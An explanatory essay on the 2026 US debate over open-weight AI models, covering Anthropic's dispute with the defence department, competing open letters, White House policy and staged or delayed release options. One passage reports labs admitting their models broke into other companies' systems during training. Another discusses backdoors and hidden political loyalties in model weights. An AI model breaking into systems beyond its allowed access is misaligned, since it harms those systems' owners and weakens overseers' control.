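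OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the department's terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. A refusal protects the public only if every capable provider refuses, which is impossible once a good open model is available. Still, Anthropic's refusal started a public argument about what the military wanted to do with AI. If the department had downloaded a model instead, there would have been no supplier to object and perhaps no argument.

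Many people would say that Anthropic had no right to refuse. Trump accused it of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth told the company that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over his department. Americans can't vote Amodei out as they can a president. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance today could refuse next year to serve a government whose tax policy it dislikes. Konwinski made much the same complaint about the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

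The complaint is weaker when a customer can go elsewhere. The judge in California noted that the department could choose another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Anthropic would have had a real veto only if nobody else could supply a comparable model. Open weights guard against that situation, so they protect elected governments from private companies, but they protect unelected governments just as well.

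A law against mass surveillance would be better than either, because it would apply whichever model the government used and because voters could change it. Anthropic explained its refusal by saying that the law hadn't kept up, which also suggests that the law should change. People whose governments ignore their own laws don't have this option, and for them a supplier's refusal may be worth having even if it only causes delay.

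### The July letters

While the courts considered Anthropic's case, the Trump administration was debating what to do about Chinese open models. In 2025 an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, which restricts American firms from supplying listed companies, but the administration held off (The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

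Kimi K3 revived the question in July. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising the New York Times, reports that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. A White House official also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable by training Kimi K3 on its output.

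Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions". They accepted that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models gives a few providers control of critical technology.

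The letter kept its original date as more names were added, so reports disagree about whether OpenAI signed it. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) correctly reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed on the first afternoon. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories by the next day, including OpenAI. Google signed the same weekend. Anthropic was still not among the 235 signatories that Willison (2026) counted by August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*.

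Most of the signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Microsoft rents out computers, as does Amazon, which appears on the August version of the letter. Smaller signatories such as Fireworks charge to run open models for customers. The closed laboratories had an interest in the opposite policy. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and had urged the government to restrict their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. A former Commerce Department official told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. The list of 235 companies therefore shows how much business depends on open models, but it is little evidence of whether releasing them is safe.

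Amodei replied on July 27. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban, and argued that one would do little for safety because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a crackdown on distillation, which would make its models harder to imitate.

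The main factual disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly but a defence could take years. The signatories' argument is more convincing for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. They also reasonably argue that closed models aren't automatically safe. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training.

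A second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. On the first day, 1,134 individual employees of AI companies had signed it (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)), and the total had reached 1,324 by the time Willison wrote. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

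The core request doesn't mention open weights, so a company could support both letters, as OpenAI more or less did. The two aims could still conflict, because governments could slow AI research at a handful of laboratories by inspecting their data centres, but many more organisations would have to cooperate if open models became good enough to do the research.

### What Washington decided

On August 4, the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it covers closed models and explicitly doesn't restrict open ones after release. Xinhua adds that open-weight models could be reviewed later if their capabilities increase sharply. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so the public can't check these accounts against the text.

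That left the question of Chinese models unresolved. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Officials relied on narrower measures, such as bans on government use. The Defense Department, for example, bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek.

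In November the government acted on chips instead, with new rules that require overseas data centres to identify their users if they serve companies in China and several other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Jensen Huang, who had led the campaign for the July 24 letter, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. His resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to the former head of a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

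The United States has restricted the supply of computing power but not model weights. This makes sense, because a ban on weights would come too late for any model that people have already downloaded. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if America abandoned open models, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones, whatever safeguards they had. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who release open models that meet set standards for safety and performance.

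### Between open and closed

Developers don't have to choose between publishing the weights on the first day and keeping them secret forever. The table compares the main options.

| Option | Who can examine the weights | Can users keep a copy? | Can the developer still stop misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted research access | Approved people only | No | Yes |
| Staged release | Approved people, then everyone | At the last stage | Until the last stage |
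| Release after a delay | Everyone, eventually | Yes, of an older model | Until the release |
| Immediate release | Everyone | Yes | No |

**Vetted access** keeps much of the benefit of detection, since approved researchers can search the weights for bias or backdoors. Everyone else has to trust those researchers, as they would an independent auditor, and nobody can take away a copy of the weights. Vetted access also gives power to whoever does the vetting, and a government that chooses who may use a model could use that power to exclude its critics. In June, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to the analysis firm Stratfor. Anthropic got permission the same day to release Mythos 5 to a small approved group.

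**Staged release** eventually provides all the benefits of open weights. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first had security partners test the model, then let customers use it through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If testers find a serious problem at an early stage, the developer can withhold the weights. Once the weights are public, the developer has no more control than if it had released everything at once.

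**Delaying the release of weights** gives defenders time to prepare. This helps more against hacking than against biological attacks, since Amodei expects a defence against a new virus to take a long time. A delay can also deter abuse, because a company that hid a political loyalty in its model would know that outsiders could examine the weights a year later. If the company published a hash of the weights at launch, outsiders could check that the file it later released was the same one, but not that its service had been running those weights. Until the release, users who wanted to escape an abuse would have to use an older model.

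The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a way to make such releases routine. The leading laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law to cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give users more American models to switch to. But the laboratories would release open-weight "versions" of their models, and if these differed from the commercial models, examining them would reveal much less about the closed services.

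Someone also has to decide which models need these precautions. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the safety group Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November, sets out a process:

1. Before release, the developer imitates an attacker by removing the model's safeguards and retraining it to be as dangerous as possible, then tests that version.
2. The developer compares the results with what people can already do using other models and tools, to estimate how much risk the release would add.
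3. It considers who could misuse the model, in what settings, and how well society could withstand the harm.
4. It puts the model in one of three zones. Green models can go out in full. Yellow ones need a staged or restricted release, and the developer suspends the release of red ones.

Testing the altered version is sensible, because a criminal would use that one. The comparison with existing tools is more troublesome, because if every developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. Their framework relies on overall judgment instead of fixed tests for each factor, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It is also voluntary, and Z.AI competes with companies that might release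 sooner.

The framework's list of misuse risks also omits government surveillance, which would be hard to prevent by any of these methods. Developers can try to keep knowledge of dangerous viruses out of a model by filtering its training data. Researchers are also experimenting with putting selected abilities in separate modules, which a developer could withhold from the public version. But using a model to read a dissident's messages takes the same skills as using it to summarise a business report, and a developer can't remove those skills without making the model useless.
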